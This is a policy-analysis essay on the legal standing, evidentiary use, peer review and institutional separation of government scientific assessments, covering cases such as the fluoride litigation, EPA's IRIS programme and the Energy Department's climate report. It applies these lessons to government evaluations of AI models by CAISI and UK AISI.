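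Judge Silberman, who joined the Tozzi decision, suggested a different approach. He thought the listing worked as a rule because HHS "authoritatively proclaims which substances qualify as known carcinogens". Under that approach, an official who sorts products into formal categories takes a greater legal risk than one who publishes measurements.

Hylas (2017), in *Final Agency Action in the Administrative Procedure Act*, criticises the second part of the Bennett test because it seems to stop courts from reviewing non-binding guidance until an agency enforces it. The problem is worse for a report, because the agency may never enforce anything. The Fourth Circuit said people should fight over such reports through politics. That seems right when a report describes a risk that many products share, but it is less satisfying for a small firm whose only product does badly in a government test, because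 voters are unlikely to take up its cause.

### Reports as evidence

A company that can't sue to remove a report may still face it in someone else's lawsuit. Courts normally exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered as proof of what it asserts. A government report is hearsay when its authors don't testify. Federal Rule of Evidence 803(8) makes an exception for public records. In civil cases, the exception covers "factual findings from a legally authorized investigation" unless the other side shows that the source or the circumstances make the record untrustworthy.

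The Supreme Court settled how far this exception reaches in Beech Aircraft v. Rainey (1988). A Navy training aircraft had crashed in Alabama in 1982, killing both pilots. Their spouses sued the manufacturer, blaming a loss of engine power. The manufacturer offered as evidence a Navy investigator's report that named pilot error as the most probable cause. The investigator did not rule out a loss of power, and he wrote that it was "almost impossible" to determine exactly what had happened, because both pilots were dead and fire had destroyed most of the aircraft.

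Lower courts had disagreed about whether "factual findings" meant only bare facts, such as the position of the wreckage, or also an investigator's conclusions. The Supreme Court unanimously chose the broader reading. It saw no clear line between fact and opinion, and held that a judge may admit a conclusion if it rests on a factual investigation and is trustworthy. The investigator's conclusion was admissible despite his hedges, but the other side could cite them to argue that the jury should give it little weight.

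If an agency writes in a disclaimer that its tests were not comprehensive, the judge may still admit the results, and the jury can take the disclaimer into account. Congress can bar a report from court by statute, as it has for some accident investigations, but an agency can't do this on its own. A plaintiff who offers the report only to show that a company had been warned doesn't need a hearsay exception.

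Judges do exclude some reports. They consider how promptly the investigators worked, how skilled they were, whether they held a hearing, and whether they had a motive to slant the result. They are also wary of unfinished work. In 1998 the Fifth Circuit upheld a judge's refusal to admit federal road safety staff's memos on vehicle rollovers, because the memos gave employees' views that the agency had not adopted. In Beech the Supreme Court left open whether a legal conclusion counts as a factual finding. An official statement that a product failed 30 of 100 tests is therefore more likely to be admitted than a statement that its maker was negligent.

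### Contradicting an earlier finding

A report can also constrain the agency that wrote it. FCC v. Fox Television Stations (2009) arose when the Federal Communications Commission began to treat a single swear word on live television as indecent, after tolerating such slips for years. The Supreme Court upheld the change 5–4. It held that an agency changing its policy must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it, but need not prove the new policy better than the old one. The agency owes a more detailed explanation if the new policy rests on factual findings that contradict those behind the old one.

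A disclaimer does not remove this duty, but the Court was writing about findings that underlay an earlier policy. If an agency publishes a study and never bases a policy on it, Fox doesn't clearly require the agency to explain a later change of mind about the science. A separate, older rule may require an explanation, because it lets a court strike down a decision if the agency's reasoning, as Raul and Zampa quote the Supreme Court, "runs counter to the evidence before the agency". An agency that ignores its own contrary report when it issues a regulation gives a challenger an obvious argument.

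### Fluoride

The litigation over fluoride in drinking water shows what can happen to a report that carefully limits its conclusions. In August 2024 the National Toxicology Program (NTP) published a monograph reviewing research on fluoride and children's development. It concluded with "moderate confidence" that higher exposures, such as drinking water with more than 1.5 milligrams of fluoride per litre (mg/L), are associated with lower IQ in children. The studies it relied on came mostly from countries such as China, India and Mexico, where some people take in much more fluoride than most Americans do. The Department of Health and Human Services recommends 0.7 mg/L in American water, and the NTP stated that it had too little data to determine whether that level affects children's IQ.

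The following month, Judge Edward Chen ruled against EPA in a TSCA case about the risk to children's IQ at 0.7 mg/L. According to Beveridge & Diamond, no court had previously ordered EPA to start this kind of rulemaking after the agency rejected a citizens' petition. The law firm says he based his decision on the monograph, whose validity the American Academy of Pediatrics and others had questioned.

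The judge used the monograph as strong evidence that fluoride is a hazard at some dose, without claiming that the NTP had found harm at 0.7 mg/L. He then asked whether Americans' exposure was far enough below the hazardous dose. EPA normally wants a tenfold margin between the hazardous dose and exposure, to allow for unusually sensitive people. Comparing water at 1.5 mg/L with water at 0.7 mg/L gives a margin of only about two.

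He also relied on a separate analysis that pooled several studies of mothers and children. It linked each additional 0.28 mg/L of fluoride in a pregnant woman's urine to a loss of one IQ point in her child. The typical level in pregnant American women was about 0.8 mg/L. The NTP had considered evidence of this kind, about low exposures, too limited to support a conclusion.

His ruling, as Bergeson and colleagues quote it, "does not conclude with certainty that fluoridated water is injurious to public health". TSCA required him to decide whether there was an unreasonable risk, and he thought there could be one without proof of harm at the exact dose. This is a fair reading of the law, and it doesn't contradict the monograph. But his finding depends heavily on the margin of ten, a convention regulators use to allow for what they don't know. The NTP had left the question about 0.7 mg/L open,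 and he used the convention to reach a finding against fluoridation. A judge who required direct evidence at that level could accept every sentence of the monograph and rule for EPA.

EPA objected on appeal to how the monograph had entered the case, and did not ask for review of Judge Chen's factual findings. The two sides had agreed not to present the monograph at the first trial, in 2020. Judge Chen nevertheless declined to rule, paused the case to wait for the final version, and later held a second trial, even though both sides had asked him to decide on the evidence he already had. The Ninth Circuit held in *Food & Water Watch v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) that he had taken over the parties' job of choosing the evidence. It sent the case back for him to decide on the first trial's record alone, without the final monograph, and to reconsider whether the plaintiffs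 have standing.

The plaintiffs asked for a rehearing. tdefender, a newsletter sympathetic to them, reports in *Appeals Court Was Wrong to Throw Out Landmark Water Fluoridation Ruling* that they argued EPA had once called the forthcoming review "indisputably central" and had never made this objection before the appeal. In August 2026 they also asked the Supreme Court to extend their deadline for filing a petition to 19 October. Food & Water Watch's *Application for an Extension of Time to File a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) explains that the appeal court had not yet ruled on their request to clarify what evidence about standing Judge Chen could consider.

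The monograph is out of the case for now, for a reason unrelated to the NTP's stated limits. Its largest effect may have been outside the case. The newsletter reports that Utah, Florida and more than 80 communities have voted to end fluoridation since the 2024 ruling, but it doesn't show how many did so because of the monograph. EPA has also begun its own assessment of fluoride's toxicity, according to Water Online's *EPA Hits Key Milestone In Expedited Review Of Fluoride Under The Safe Drinking Water Act*. EPA currently allows up to 4 mg/L in drinking water. If it lowers that limit because of findings that contradict those behind the current one, *Fox* would require a detailed explanation.

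### An AI evaluation under these rules

If Z.ai sued to have CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 set aside, it would probably lose. CAISI compared the model with others, as EPA did with respirators, and did not order anyone to do anything. Moonshot AI would have an even harder time challenging the joint assessment of Kimi K3, because the evaluators labelled it preliminary and a court might therefore not consider it final.

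CAISI's position is less secure than EPA's was in the tobacco case, because no statute confines CAISI to research. That position would also change if another agency based a rule on CAISI's results. For example, a purchasing rule might ban federal agencies from using any model that CAISI ranks below a certain level on resistance to hijacking. A developer could challenge that rule directly and might also be able to challenge the ranking under Tozzi. Because the Commerce Department is headquartered in Washington, the developer could generally choose to sue there, where the D.C. Circuit's precedents apply.

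A developer's cheaper option is to ask for a correction. Since 2002, federal agencies, including CAISI's parent NIST, have had to run a process for complaints about the quality of information they publish. But in 2006 the Fourth Circuit held, in a dispute about salt and blood pressure, that the law behind this process gives nobody an enforceable right to accurate information. CAISI would have to consider Z.ai's complaint but could reject it.

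CAISI has less protection against the use of its reports as evidence. A hospital suing a developer after an AI-assisted attack could offer as evidence a CAISI report finding that the model had helped with most malicious requests. The developer could object that CAISI tested a different version, that a different test setup would have changed the score, or that CAISI, which has no statute of its own, had not carried out a "legally authorized investigation". It could also point to the White House's interventions at CAISI as a reason to distrust the result. Some of these objections could succeed. A disclaimer that the report is not a regulatory determination would add little to them, because the hospital would not be claiming that it is one.

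The evidence rule can also help developers. A company could offer a favourable evaluation to show that it took reasonable care, much as the aircraft maker used the Navy's report. A disclaimer is useful here, because UK AISI's statement that its tests are not safety certificates would make it harder for a company to present one as official approval. The American rule refers to "a public office" and doesn't expressly exclude foreign ones, so a party could use a British evaluation as evidence in an American trial. A suit to set that evaluation aside would go to a British court, and British courts have no equivalent of the Bennett test.

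The duty to explain a contradiction would matter once an agency had based a policy on an evaluation. If the Commerce Department restricted a model because CAISI found that it could attack business networks, and later lifted the restriction on the ground that the model could not, Fox would normally require a detailed explanation. The department might be able to cite a newer test or better safeguards. However, Congress has exempted most export control decisions from this kind of court review, and the government used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable in 2026. The duty would have more force if Congress created a licensing scheme and left its decisions open to ordinary review.

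## What does peer review add to an assessment's standing?

Judges can decide whether a company may sue over a report without deciding whether the report's science is right. Peer review is the usual check on the science. Specialists who did not write the draft examine its methods and whether its conclusions follow. Their review helps a regulator who wants to adopt the assessment and a judge who has to decide whether to trust it, but it gives the assessment no legal force.

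### The American rules

The White House budget office, which oversees how US agencies regulate, set the first government-wide standards for peer review in December 2004. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Peer Review*, critics feared that the original proposal would create a centralised system that politicians or regulated companies could manipulate. The final version left much of the choice about peer review to agencies.

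The Office of Management and Budget's *Final Information Quality Bulletin for Peer Review* (2005) defines a scientific assessment as an evaluation of a body of scientific or technical knowledge. It typically combines several sources of data, models and assumptions, and uses professional judgement to fill gaps. The definition depends on a document's content, not its legal effect, so it covers both a toxicity review that binds nobody and a risk evaluation that obliges EPA to write a rule.

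Agencies must get a peer review of any scientific information they expect to have a clear and substantial effect on important public policies or private decisions. They can choose the form, such as letters from a few experts, but must publish the reviewers' names and report. The rules are stricter for a "highly influential" assessment, which is one that could have an impact of more than $500 million in any year, or that is novel, controversial, precedent-setting or of significant interest to several agencies. With rare exceptions, the agency can't use its own scientists to review such an assessment. It must also explain the key data and models to the reviewers and publish a written response to their criticisms.

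The bulletin instructs agencies to have reviewers advise only on the science, not on policy questions such as how much uncertainty is acceptable. The agency must consider the reviewers' comments but may reject them.

While reviewers have a draft, it must carry a disclaimer that it does not represent "any agency determination or policy". If the draft bears closely on a regulation under discussion, the disclaimer must appear on every page. Agencies must also discourage states, foreign bodies and private organisations from using the draft. The disclaimer is temporary, unlike UK AISI's statement that it is not a regulator. It could help an agency show a court that it has not yet made up its mind, but it does not apply to the final version.

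Review can change what an assessment concludes. A 2019 draft of the fluoride monograph called fluoride a presumed hazard to children's cognitive development. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, twice found that the monograph did not adequately support this conclusion. The final version, published five years after the first draft, replaced the hazard label with the more cautious conclusion that Judge Chen later relied on.

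CAISI's published assessments plausibly count as influential since, according to the bulletin, a government's description of a technology can affect its commercial viability. But several exemptions could apply. An agency can skip review of certain national security information if review would interfere with secrecy or speed. It can also skip review when it decides on an individual licence or permit, unless it judges that review is practical and that the science is novel or likely to set a precedent. The science behind the first licence for a frontier AI model would probably be novel and set a precedent. The bulletin also covers only what agencies distribute to the public, so CAISI would not need peer review for results it gives privately to the White House.

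Nobody can enforce the bulletin in court, but an agency that bases a regulation on influential science must certify in the official record that it complied with the bulletin. That puts the review before any judge who hears a challenge to the regulation.

### The gold standard science order

President Trump's executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, signed on 23 May 2025, lists nine standards for federal science, including reproducibility, openness about uncertainty, unbiased peer review and freedom from conflicts of interest. Few scientists would object to these as ideals. The order also tells agencies to publish the data and models behind influential information where practicable, including source code. The bulletin had required agencies only to give reviewers enough information to understand the data and models.

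The larger change is that each agency head puts a political appointee in charge of handling alleged violations of the agency's scientific standards and correcting scientific information. The appointee "may" consult scientists when setting up this process. Unless another law provides a different route, complaints can only go through this process. PEER, a group that supports public employees, objected that the appointees need no scientific expertise and that nobody can appeal their decisions. For national security work, the order applies only as far as the agency head chooses.

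The formal procedures for peer review have changed less. EPA's *Implementation of Gold Standard Science* (2026) still uses the bulletin's two categories. The agency renewed the charters of its scientific advisory boards and named new peer review coordinators after a reorganisation, but it was still developing its training and its measures of success. The Department of Commerce's *Gold Standard Science Implementation Plan* (2025) paused an earlier policy that required a scientific integrity officer in each bureau. It also reported that NIST, CAISI's parent, had recently streamlined many of its peer review processes and would survey staff about the change after a year.

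EPA's work on formaldehyde is a good test of how much the new order constrains an agency. Formaldehyde is a gas used to make wood products and plastics. It irritates the eyes and nose, and long exposure to high levels can cause cancer. In 2024 an outside panel criticised the cancer estimate and long-term exposure limit that EPA planned to take from another of its programmes, and largely advised against using them. EPA's leaders at the time kept them anyway. In December 2025 their successors proposed dropping both figures, citing the same panel and the order. EPA's *Formaldehyde; Updated Draft Risk Calculation Memorandum* (2025) instead relies on short-term irritation alone, on the grounds that concentrations too low to irritate people are also too low to give them cancer.

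EPA had started from 0.5 ppm, a level at which volunteers showed no irritation, and divided it by three because some people are more sensitive than others, which gave about 0.17 ppm. Under the proposal, EPA would start from 0.3 ppm and not divide it, which nearly doubles the concentration at which it would identify a short-term risk. EPA still finds that formaldehyde presents an unreasonable risk, but inhalation would no longer contribute to that finding for workers in five categories of use.

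EPA wrote that it was "not seeking peer review" because the proposal relied extensively on earlier reviews. *A Year in, the Trump Administration is Exercising “Gold Standard” Suppression* (Gehrke and Pacenza, 2026) calls this hypocritical. EPA has a case, since one panel had said that a limit based on irritation needs no allowance for sensitive people, and another had suggested dividing the starting point by one or three. But neither panel had reviewed the new combination of a 0.3 ppm starting point, no allowance for sensitive people and no separate cancer estimate.

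A fresh review could have been useful. EPA defends 0.3 ppm partly by citing four studies of volunteers that reported no effects from constant exposure at that level. But its own table records that people in one of those studies reported discomfort after the first two hours of breathing 0.24 ppm. A reviewer would have asked EPA to explain this, and there may be a good explanation.

### Review by governments

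Scientists review the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and governments approve the summaries. Member governments agree on an outline. They and observer organisations then nominate authors, and a bureau of elected scientists selects them. The authors assess published research and write a first draft, on which outside experts comment. The authors then revise the draft and send it to both experts and governments. Review editors check that the authors have considered every substantial comment, and the IPCC later publishes the comments and replies. For the 2021 volume on physical science, 234 authors received more than 78,000 comments.

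Governments then comment on the final draft of a short summary for policymakers and send delegates to a meeting that approves it line by line. Approval requires consensus, so a single country can hold up a sentence. The authors attend and must be satisfied that each change is consistent with the full report. Governments accept the full report as a whole, without editing it.

IPCC reports must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. For example, the IPCC can report that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require global carbon dioxide emissions to reach net zero around 2050, but it can't tell governments to choose that limit. The UN's AI panel has a similar rule, but its mandate is too new to judge how well the rule works. Government nominees can comment on the International AI Safety Report but can't approve it.

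Approval does affect wording. In Madrid in 1995, delegates argued at length before settling on a "discernible" human influence on climate instead of the stronger "appreciable". In Berlin in 2014, they removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, which some governments feared others would use against them in treaty negotiations. Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained afterwards that delegates accepted his part of the summary only after the authors had cut almost three-quarters of it. The removed material stayed in the longer documents. These cases suggest that approval is more likely to leave out an awkward truth than to insert a falsehood, because the authors can refuse false sentences but need governments to accept the true ones.

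The argument for putting up with this is that governments will find it hard to dispute a summary they have approved. The evidence is mixed. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait stopped a UN climate conference from "welcoming" the same report.

A finding can also have great influence without governments approving it line by line. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order requiring the Netherlands to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The court relied on an IPCC range of 25–40% for developed countries, which appeared in a chapter of a 2007 report but not in the approved summary. It gave weight to governments' repeated references to the range in later climate negotiations. So governments can endorse a finding after publication without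 controlling how scientists first word it.

### The Energy Department's climate report

On 29 July 2025 the US Energy Department released a 141-page climate assessment that had gone through a much less thorough process. Energy Secretary Chris Wright picked five authors from outside the department, all known for doubting mainstream conclusions about climate change, and gave them two months, according to E&E News' *Scientists slam inaccuracies in DOE climate change report*. The resulting report, *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Christy, Curry and colleagues, 2025), questioned how severe global warming would be, and EPA used it in proposing to repeal its own endangerment finding.

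The department told the public that its own scientists had rigorously reviewed the report, but emails that came out in a later lawsuit make this hard to accept. One reviewer wrote on 21 July, two days before the date on the report, that its many topics "would take more time to properly review". Another admitted to lacking the technical depth of scientists at the department's laboratories, as E&E News' *DOE sees bigger role for climate contrarians, records show* reports. *US Department of Energy (DOE) scientists blasted climate report* (Waldman, 2026) found that internal reviewers used words such as "misleading" and "unjustified".

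The writer of an email published by the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, reminded the authors that they had "the ultimate pen" and guessed that they would reject most of one laboratory reviewer's comments. Authors normally have the last word in peer review, including on IPCC chapters. The department's process was weaker in other respects, because it used internal reviewers for a plainly controversial assessment, gave them very little time and refused to name them. The bulletin's stricter rules call for outside reviewers whose names are published.

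More than 85 scientists sent the department their own review during the public comment period. They said the report relied on selectively chosen studies and on small passages lifted to support its arguments. Andrew Dessler, the atmospheric scientist who coordinated the response, contrasted the report with IPCC assessments, which involve hundreds of scientists and several rounds of review, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2025).

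A department spokesman replied that researchers and policy experts from its science office and national laboratories had reviewed the report, and that public comment opened it to "wider peer review" (The Guardian, *Trump team's contentious climate report makes a mockery of science*, 2025). But according to the bulletin, public comment is no substitute for peer review, because it doesn't guarantee that qualified, impartial specialists will examine the draft. The Department of Energy (2025) also stressed that its five authors were independent and had evaluated peer-reviewed research. This doesn't answer the complaint about selection, since someone can assemble a misleading assessment entirely from sound studies.

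A group of sceptics can still usefully test a consensus. Lupia, Goodman and colleagues (2025), in *A Response to OSTP Agency Guidance for Implementing Gold Standard Science*, welcomed scepticism but argued that critics of a scientific claim should meet the same standards as its supporters. The Energy Department could have met those standards by giving its authors' draft to independent reviewers before publishing it.

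The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a 1972 law that requires groups advising the government to have balanced membership and, generally, open meetings. The government claimed an exception for groups that only exchange facts or information. Mealey's *Mass. Federal Judge Rules ‘Secret’ Climate Change Resistance Group Subject To FACA* (2025) reports that Judge William Young rejected that argument in September 2025 but denied an immediate injunction because he saw no irreparable injury. The government later stopped contesting the violation. Bloomberg Government's *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares* (2026) reports that Young declared on 30 January 2026 that the department had broken the law. The group had met in secret at least 18 times, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists'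 *Trump DOE's Climate Skepticism Effort Violated Federal Law, Judge Rules*.

Six months after the report was published, the judge ruled on how the department had run the group but did not decide whether its climate science was right. The plaintiffs could win because Congress had made rules about advisory groups that a court could enforce. They could not have sued to enforce the bulletin, even though its rules bear more directly on the report's quality.

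Speed alone doesn't explain the report's problems. In August 2025 the National Academies announced their own study of the evidence behind the endangerment finding, and they published it about six weeks later, after independent reviewers had examined it. *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions on U.S. Climate, Health, and Welfare* (2025) concluded that the evidence had grown stronger since 2009. The Academies could move quickly because they had established procedures and many earlier assessments to draw on.

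### Reviewing AI tests in advance

Even six weeks may be too long for an AI evaluator, who may have only days or weeks to test a model before release.

| Assessment | Approximate time | Review before publication |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC physical science report, 2021 | Four years from outline to approval | Experts, then experts and governments, then line-by-line approval of the summary |
| EPA formaldehyde evaluation, 2025 | Ten months from draft to final version | Public panel of outside experts |
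| Energy Department climate report, 2025 | Two months | Internal reviewers, days before release |
| National Academies climate report, 2025 | Six weeks | Independent reviewers |

CAISI published its GLM-5.2 assessment nine days after finishing it. Review by a panel like EPA's would have taken months, and users might have moved on to another model by then. Longer review still suits broad syntheses such as the International AI Safety Report, which don't have to be ready before a particular product goes on sale.

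For individual AI models, reviewers could examine the method before testers apply it. The Office of Management and Budget recommends that experts check the choice of data and the design of a model before an agency spends time and money using them. Its exemption for urgent health and safety information covers, for example, findings from a clinical trial whose design had adequate peer review before the trial began, so the agency can release the results quickly.

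An AI evaluator could do much the same. Once or twice a year, outside specialists would review its test tasks, the number of attempts each model gets, how hard testers try to draw out the model's abilities, and the formula for combining scores. They would also agree in advance on which claims a given result would support. For instance, if a model succeeded in one of ten attempts to attack a simulated network, the evaluator might say that the model can sometimes complete such an attack, but not how often it would succeed against real companies. When a new model arrived, the evaluator would run the approved tests and publish the results and any departures from the method. Reviewers could check a sample of the results later.

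Reviewing the method in advance would have helped with the two conflicting ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2, because the evaluators would have had to keep to the agreed test setup or explain any change. Advance review would also make it harder for an official to choose the tests or the wording after seeing which company did badly.

However, clinical trials measure outcomes that stay much the same from year to year, while AI tests go out of date. GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 both scored at or near full marks on one mathematics test, so that test can hardly distinguish between stronger models. Evaluators also have to improvise, because a new model may need different prompts or tools to show what it can do. A method that forbade such changes could make a dangerous model look safe. Evaluators could keep the approved tests as a minimum and report improvised ones separately, marked as unreviewed.

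Finding reviewers would be difficult too. Many of the people who know most about testing frontier models work for or receive money from the companies that make them, and the bulletin tells agencies to scrutinise such ties. Reviewers would also need to see test tasks that are kept confidential because developers could train models on them if they were published. Some reviewers would need security clearance. An evaluator would therefore have to recruit and clear a standing panel well before a developer handed over its next model.

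## Does it help to put assessors and regulators in separate bodies?

Employing assessors and regulators in separate organisations is a more permanent safeguard than peer review, in which reviewers work on an assessment for only a few weeks or months. Companies that distrust a regulator's science sometimes ask for this separation, and so do scientists who fear pressure from regulators. American and European experience suggests that it protects independence less than either group hopes. An assessor's influence seems to depend more on whether the regulator has to respond to the assessment than on separation.

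### The Red Book

In the 1970s, American regulators fought bitter disputes over saccharin, asbestos and other suspected carcinogens, and Congress asked for a study of whether a separate body should assess the risks. A National Research Council committee published the study in 1983 as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, usually called the Red Book. It defined risk assessment as using the known facts to describe how exposure to a hazard affects health, and risk management as choosing what to do about the hazard, which also involves engineering, economics and politics.

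The committee divided risk assessment into four steps. Assessors ask whether a chemical causes a particular harm (hazard identification) and how the harm varies with the dose (dose-response assessment). They estimate how much of the chemical people encounter (exposure assessment). Then they combine these results into a description of the risk and its uncertainty (risk characterisation).

An industry group and a bill in Congress both proposed moving risk assessment out of the regulatory agencies. The committee advised against this. It wanted agencies to keep assessment and management distinct in their documents, so that readers could tell scientific findings from economic or political considerations, but it found no clear evidence that separating the staff made policy less likely to influence the science. It acknowledged that this conclusion was partly a judgement, because the agencies were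 hard to compare.

The committee also thought separation had drawbacks. Assessors need to know which options a regulator is considering to estimate exposure under each, and the regulator needs to hear from assessors how weak the evidence is. (A White House official made a similar argument for moving CAISI's leaders closer to the president's advisers.) An outside body would also be slower to produce what the regulator needed. The committee thought the basic problem was a shortage of data, which no reorganisation would fix.

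*Organizational Arrangements for Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the National Academies' Red Book, describes how agencies had organized risk assessment and regulation. Keeping the two together had risks. In 1979, before its own scientists had evaluated the key toxicity data, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that it might act against nitrite, a meat preservative. EPA had a separate cancer group that assessed about 150 chemicals from 1976, but the EPA office that regulated toxic substances didn't use it, apparently because the group's assessments took too long.

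Some outside experts were very influential in FDA's decisions. After Congress required FDA to check that older prescription drugs worked, the agency asked the National Research Council to rate them. The council's panels met in private and often justified a rating in only a paragraph or two, yet FDA usually accepted the rating and acted on it. For non-prescription medicines, FDA appointed 17 panels, which met 522 times over nine years and reviewed 722 ingredients. FDA published their recommendations as proposed rules. In both cases, FDA asked the panels a question because it had a decision to make.

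The National Academies committee recommended that agencies publish a written assessment before deciding whether to regulate, and have independent scientists review it. The committee did not want the review to bind the agency, because the agency had to take responsibility for its own actions. But the committee thought the agency should discuss any important criticism when proposing a rule, and that a court might later examine its reply.

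Two later reports from the same council recommended that officials and scientists confer before an assessment begins. *Understanding Risk* (1996) warned that an assessment could be technically sound and still answer the wrong questions. It recommended that officials, scientists and affected people discuss what to study at the outset and keep talking during the analysis. *Science and Decisions* (2009) added a planning stage in which managers and assessors list the ways to reduce a risk, so that the assessment can compare them. For instance, if a factory could use either of two solvents, assessors may only need to find out which is less harmful, not determine a safe dose for each. The 2009 committee still wanted to stop managers from influencing the scientific conclusions. It also worried about delays, such as in EPA's assessment of the solvent trichloroethylene, which had been under way since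 the 1980s.

### IRIS: assessors inside the regulator

EPA set up the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS) in 1985, mainly so that its offices would evaluate the toxicity of chemicals consistently. IRIS covered the first two of the Red Book's four steps. The offices that regulate air, water, chemicals and contaminated land usually estimated exposure, and they decided what to do.

The main product of an IRIS assessment is a number. In 2016 IRIS estimated how much ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilise medical equipment, adds to a person's chance of getting cancer if they breathe it for a lifetime:

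extra risk = 0.005 × concentration in micrograms per cubic metre.

An official who accepts an extra risk of 1 in 10,000 can use IRIS's estimate of 0.005 per microgram per cubic metre to calculate that the air may contain 0.02 micrograms of the gas per cubic metre. IRIS doesn't choose the acceptable risk, but if its estimate had been five times smaller, the same official would have allowed five times as much gas. An IRIS estimate can therefore have a large effect on a regulation without being binding.

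At first the regulating offices wrote the assessments and agreed on them in working groups. In 1996 EPA moved the work to its research office. EPA later explained on its website, in a passage quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *EPA Leadership Strip the Agency of Its Ability to Protect Us*, that this was deliberate and kept IRIS's toxicity information independent of the offices that used it. From 2004 the White House budget office coordinated comments from other agencies. In 2009 EPA took that job back and adopted a 13-step process. In outline, EPA scientists reviewed the research and wrote a draft, and other EPA offices and federal agencies commented on it. Outside experts and the public then commented. EPA revised the draft, consulted the other agencies again and published the result.

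EPA's research office housed IRIS separately from the offices that wrote rules, but the same political leaders controlled both. Under the 2009 process, EPA hoped to finish most assessments in 23 months, after completing only four in the 2006 and 2007 financial years. The formaldehyde assessment took far longer. EPA began updating it in the late 1990s and published the final version in August 2024. Part of the delay was scientific, because a National Academies committee severely criticised a 2010 draft for failing to explain its methods clearly. But EPA had a revised draft in 2017 and left it in internal review, according to Chemical Processing's *EPA's Formaldehyde U-Turn Sparks Battle Over Science and Safety*. The campaign group Environmental Defense Fund alleges that political appointees suppressed it. EPA restarted the assessment in 2021, under a new president.

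Industry's main complaint was that IRIS made a cautious assumption at every step and so arrived at absurdly low limits. Critics said its ethylene oxide figure was at least 10,000 times lower than the level that occurs naturally in the human body. This comparison is weaker evidence against the figure than it seems, because IRIS was estimating the extra cancers from breathing in more of the gas, and the body's own supply might cause some cancers too. It does suggest that nobody could easily check the estimate by studying people with such small exposures. EPA now argues that two of IRIS's statistical choices made the figure up to five times too strict.

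Scientific reviewers became more favourable over time. In 2023 a National Academies committee found that the evidence supported IRIS's conclusions on formaldehyde. The 2024 panel largely advised EPA against using the figures from that same assessment. Both groups could be right, since an estimate can be defensible in general but poorly suited to a particular legal decision.

In January 2025 more than 80 industry groups asked EPA to stop relying on IRIS, according to Inside Climate News' *Dismantling of EPA's Scientific Research Arm Fulfills Key Chemical Industry Goal*. The following month Republicans introduced the No IRIS Act in both houses of Congress. ProPublica reports that the bill would bar EPA from using IRIS assessments in rules, enforcement, permits and maps of health risks. PolicySoup's *No IRIS Act of 2025* shows the House version still in committee in mid-2026.

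EPA did much of this without waiting for Congress. It broke up its research office, and on 27 April 2026 its deputy administrator, David Fotouhi, gave the job of assessing chemicals to the offices that regulate them (Fotouhi 2026, *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments*). He argued that choices such as how large a safety margin to use depend partly on the law an office is acting under. He also wrote that those offices had lost time reconciling IRIS's figures with their own legal duties, which sometimes delayed protection. The existing assessments stay online, but EPA's *Integrated Risk Information System* now carries a warning that their values are "not necessarily intended for use as regulatory levels". Fotouhi told EPA offices to review past decisions that used IRIS, and encouraged outside bodies to do the same.

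The warning is accurate, and EPA could have printed it in 1985. But it now comes with an instruction to review old decisions, and together they may give companies a new argument against state permits and clean-up standards that rely on IRIS. Fotouhi's case for closer contact between assessors and regulators resembles the Red Book's, but the Red Book committee also wanted agencies to use uniform guidelines so that the same evidence would lead to similar conclusions. If each EPA office now produces its own toxicity figures, the agency could return to the inconsistency that IRIS was meant to fix.

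### NIOSH and OSHA: two departments

NIOSH and OSHA are much more separate. Congress created both in 1970, but OSHA is in the Labor Department and NIOSH is in the health department. NIOSH studies a workplace hazard and sends OSHA a "criteria document" with a recommended standard. Congress expected OSHA to make close use of these documents.

By May 1982 NIOSH had sent OSHA documents on about 100 substances and other hazards. In its first ten years, OSHA issued permanent health standards for 23 substances or processes, 14 of them in a single rule. Union petitions and dramatic discoveries of new hazards mostly determined what OSHA worked on. *Reorienting OSHA* (1989) reports that in 1989 NIOSH had recommendations for new or changed limits on more than 100 chemicals. Most of OSHA's limits still date from shortly after 1970, and the agency calls many of them outdated.

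NIOSH and OSHA rarely worked to the same schedule. In the early 1970s NIOSH staff chose their subjects with little or no input from OSHA, so NIOSH could deliver a document on a chemical that OSHA had no plans to regulate. Outside contractors often wrote the drafts, and a review that NIOSH paid for faulted them for not analysing the data critically. A court also told OSHA to examine for itself every study behind a proposed standard. OSHA responded by hiring its own scientists, and from about 1976 the two agencies often duplicated each other's work. *Partners in safety*, in Safety+Health, reports that OSHA's head, David Michaels, called this "a waste of taxpayer money" in 2011.

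OSHA also takes a long time to issue standards. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) examined 58 significant standards that OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010. They took 7 years and 9 months on average, and the slowest took 19 years. A new limit on silica dust, which scars the lungs and causes lung cancer, took even longer. Silverstein (2012) told the Senate that OSHA began work on it in 1974, after NIOSH reported that the old limit left workers at high risk. In 2016, OSHA adopted the limit that NIOSH had recommended.

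The separation from NIOSH probably explains little of this delay. OSHA has to show that a standard is technically and economically feasible in every industry it affects, which can require many visits to workplaces. Consulting small businesses can add about eight months. New political appointees change the agency's priorities every few years. OSHA officials told GAO that sharing risk assessments with NIOSH could save several months per standard, a useful but small part of nearly eight years.

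Deadlines seem to matter more. Congress or a court had set a timetable for nine of the 58 standards, and those took an average of 4 years and 7 months, about half as long as the others. Congress also excused OSHA from some of the usual procedures for at least three of the nine, so the deadlines don't explain all of the difference.

### The European Food Safety Authority

The European Union separated risk assessment from risk management by creating the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) in 2002, after the crisis over BSE ("mad cow disease") had damaged public trust in official assurances about beef. EFSA's scientific panels assess risks from food additives, pesticides, genetically modified crops and animal feed. The European Commission then drafts a decision, and national governments usually vote on it. The EU has since set up a scientific panel to advise the Commission on AI.

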